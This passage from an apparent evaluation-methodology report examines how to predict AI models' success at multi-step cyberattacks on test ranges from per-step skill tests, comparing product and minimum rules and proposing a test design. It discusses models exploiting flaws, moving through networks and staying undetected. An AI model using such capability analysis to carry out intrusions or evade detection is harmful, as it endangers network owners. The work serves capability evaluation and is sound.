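The contrast between Sol and Astra on Zero Energy is easier to explain with the product than with the minimum. Suppose an attack requires 30 independent exploitation steps, and a model succeeds at each 91% of the time, which is Sol's higher score in that domain. The model would complete all 30 only 6% of the time, while a model that succeeds at each step 100% of the time would always complete the attack. The minimum would predict success rates of 91% and 100%. However, nobody has published success rates for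 the individual steps in Zero Energy. Sol may have lacked a skill that the atomic tasks do not measure, since AISI saw the Astra models devise experiments and build their own tools in ways it had not seen on any earlier range.

### What completion rates imply for each step

If an attack has n independent steps with the same success rate, that rate is the nth root of the attack's completion rate. The table gives this per-step rate for the May results, using 95% confidence intervals for ten attempts.

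| Result | Implied success rate per step | Range from ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 on the 32-step range | 96.3% | 91.9% to 98.7% |
| 6 of 10 on the 32-step range | 98.4% | 95.9% to 99.6% |
| 3 of 10 on the 7-step range | 84.2% | 67.9% to 94.1% |

In a long chain, a small improvement at each step greatly increases the completion rate. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%. Evaluators would struggle to measure this improvement by testing each step separately. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at one step at least 98.4% of the time, they would need 186 runs of that step without a failure.

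These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because the steps are neither equal nor known to be independent. The newer Mythos checkpoint has an implied success rate per step of 98.4% on one range and 84.2% on the other, partly because AISI divided the two attacks into steps of different sizes. A model would also have a 30% completion rate if it always succeeded at 31 steps and succeeded at the remaining one 30% of the time.

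The corporate range seems to get harder towards the end. In the paper's best run, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps. The researchers estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack (this estimate is earlier than the 20-hour one above). The last ten steps would therefore take an expert about 8 hours, or about three times as long per step as the first 22.

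Mythos Preview's average in April supports the same conclusion. If the model had a 96.3% chance of success at every step and each run ended at its first failure, it would complete about 18 steps on average, and its unsuccessful runs would average about 12. AISI reported an overall average of 22, so the seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18. A hard stretch late in the attack would explain the difference, but ten runs are too few to rule out chance.

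In these ranges, the model can also keep retrying a step after a mistake until it runs out of tokens, and all the steps share one budget. The product can therefore be wrong even if every leaf test is accurate. Suppose an attack has two steps, and each needs 40 million tokens half the time and 80 million the other half. In separate tests with 100 million tokens each, the model always succeeds at both steps, so the product is 1. With 100 million tokens for the whole attack, it succeeds only when both steps need 40 million, which happens 25% of the time if the steps are independent.

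This probably doesn't fully explain AISI's results. GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of separate skill tests, with only 2.5 million tokens per task. Thirty-two such tasks would use at most 80 million tokens, within the budget for the range. Some of the range's steps must be harder than the separate tasks, or linking the steps must take additional skill or effort.

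### Evidence from long tasks

Research on AI agents outside cybersecurity gives another way to test the product rule. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord analysed data from METR, a research non-profit that compares AI performance with the time people need for the same tasks. He found that a simple model fitted the results well. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task, so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, which Ord calls the agent's half-life.

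This is the product rule with one step per minute. If an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He also cautions that the pattern may not hold for other kinds of task. Human success rates in the same data fell more slowly with task length, which might mean that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

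Ord's result supports the idea that success falls roughly exponentially as tasks get longer. It does not show that multiplying separate skill scores gives the right answer, because METR compared tasks of different lengths and did not test the parts of one task separately.

AISI's results allow a rough check. GPT-5.5 completed the 20-hour corporate range 30% of the time. If its failure rate per hour of task length were constant, it would complete 8-hour tasks 62% of the time and 12-hour tasks 49% of the time. In AISI's separate skill tests, it always succeeded on five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than 8 hours, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. It therefore failed more often on the range than the difference in length alone would suggest. This comparison is uncertain because AISI has few measurements of how long people take on its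 longest tasks.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues asked language models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. They supplied the numbers and the plan, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy at each step fell as the task went on. When they put more mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models still had this problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

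Separate skill tests cannot detect this effect because each one starts with no earlier mistakes. But a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can succeed more often than the product of its step success rates. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the model makes a mistake at each with probability 0.1, and the attack can survive one mistake but not two. If the mistakes are independent, the product is about 0.35, but the attack succeeds with probability of about 0.74.

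- If a single mistake ended the attack, as the product rule assumes, the model would succeed 35% of the time.
- If it can survive one mistake, it succeeds 74% of the time.
- If it can survive one mistake, but that mistake raises the later error rate to 0.3, it succeeds 51% of the time.

An analyst would need to know how well the model recovers from a mistake and how much the mistake affects its later work. Irregular reported that GPT-5.3-Codex failed to adapt when its assumptions proved wrong, which is consistent with both poor recovery and growing errors. In July 2026, Irregular found that Sol could complete many scenarios but still performed worse on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long period.

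### Single and chained targets

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) compared attacks on single targets with attacks on chains of targets. The benchmark has 17 tasks with one known flaw on one machine, and five chained tasks in which the model must use one machine to reach the next. It also has tasks that mix vulnerable and secure machines, and three tasks protected by a web application firewall. Each model had five attempts per task.

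| Model | Single | Mixed | Chained | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

These models are now old, but the comparison is still useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini scored the same on single targets but differently on chains. The table omits GPT-5-mini's published chained score because it is inconsistent with the model's overall score.

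The chained scores probably include credit for partial progress. With five chains, a model credited only for complete attacks would score a multiple of 20%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27% and o4-mini scored 7%. The researchers also describe models that broke into the first machine and got no further. The models may therefore have completed a smaller share of the chains than their scores in the table.

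Even with scores for complete attacks, the five attempts would complicate the comparison. Suppose a chain has two independent steps, and a model succeeds at each step 20% of the time. With five separate attempts at each step, it would complete each one at least once 67% of the time, and multiplying the two scores gives 45%. But with five attempts at the whole chain, starting over each time, it would complete the chain at least once only 18% of the time. Multiplying is correct here, but the analyst has to multiply the single-attempt rates first and then account for the retries.

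In PACEbench, several models could exploit a particular flaw on a single machine, but none succeeded when the same flaw was in a network with several machines. The models were given the flaw's location in the single-machine test, but had to find it themselves in the network test. An analyst who used the single-machine score as a leaf value for the network attack would have overestimated every model that succeeded on the single machine.

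Changing the scaffold also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on chains about fourfold, while its score on single targets less than doubled. With an existing scaffold, it scored about 23% on single targets and 7% on chains. With the researchers' own scaffold, which divides the work into reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation, it scored 41% and 27%. If evaluators use one scaffold for the leaf tests and another for the whole attack, they cannot tell whether a gap between the composed and end-to-end scores comes from the combination rule or from the scaffold.

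### A direct test

To test the rules fairly, evaluators need to measure the leaves and the whole attack under the same conditions. One design would be:

1. Choose a range and draw its attack tree, including the starting and finishing state of every step.
2. Fix the model, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts, and calculate each rule's prediction from the leaf tests before running any whole attack.
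3. Test each leaf on the same range by placing the model in the starting state for that step.
4. Run the whole attack many times, and record which steps the model attempts, where it fails, how many tokens it uses and whether it sets off alarms.
5. Repeat the process with several models and several ranges.

If a model reaches the goal by an unintended path, the evaluators should count the run as a success and report separately that the tree omitted that path. They should not redraw the tree and recalculate the predictions afterwards.

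The test is most informative when the rules' predictions differ widely. In the four-leaf example with a single way in, model B's predicted success rate is 0.125 under the product rule and 0.50 under the minimum rule. Twenty whole attacks would usually be enough to tell which is right. Suppose evaluators chose the minimum whenever the model succeeded at least six times. They would be wrong about 3% of the time if the true rate was 0.125, and about 2% of the time if it was 0.50. For model A, the predictions are 0.072 and 0.10, and telling them apart with 5% error rates would take about 1,100 attacks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, 20 attacks would cost about $3,400 and 1,100 would cost about $185,000.

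The leaf values also need to be precise. With 100 runs for each of model B's three required steps, the 95% interval for the product would be roughly 0.08 to 0.17, which is narrow enough to distinguish the two predictions.

Records from whole attacks can show why a prediction failed. The next table gives invented results for model B when its only way in is the software flaw.

| Step | Success rate from a supplied starting state | Success rate in whole attacks, after the earlier steps succeeded |
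|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Movement | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Staying undetected | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Result for the whole attack | 0.125 (product) or 0.50 (minimum) | 0.28 |

The rates in the right-hand column multiply to the observed completion rate, by the chain rule. Model B does better at movement and staying undetected after it has succeeded at the earlier steps, so the product of its separate sub-capability scores is too low. The lowest score is too high an estimate because the dependence between steps is not perfect.

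Two further comparisons would separate the possible causes. First, the evaluators would stop some attacks partway and hand the same network to a fresh copy of the model, with a short summary of what the first copy had found. If the fresh copy did better, the first copy's long record, including its mistakes, was probably hurting its performance. Second, the evaluators would give the model the correct order of steps in half of the whole attacks and only the goal in the rest. The difference in completion rates would measure how much the model loses through poor planning.

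Parts of this test already exist. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench with three nested levels, covering a single task, one branch of an attack tree and a full campaign. According to Mathur, AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version of Zero Energy. If AISI also supplied every later starting state, it could use the leaf tests to predict the results of complete attacks from outside, then compare those predictions with the actual results.

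The evaluators should also choose in advance how to score the rules. A simple measure is the average squared difference between predicted and observed completion rates. In the invented results for model B, this average is 0.024 for the product and 0.048 for the minimum, so the product is closer. A rule that works for one model may fail for another, so the evaluators should choose a rule using some models and ranges, then test it on others set aside for this purpose.
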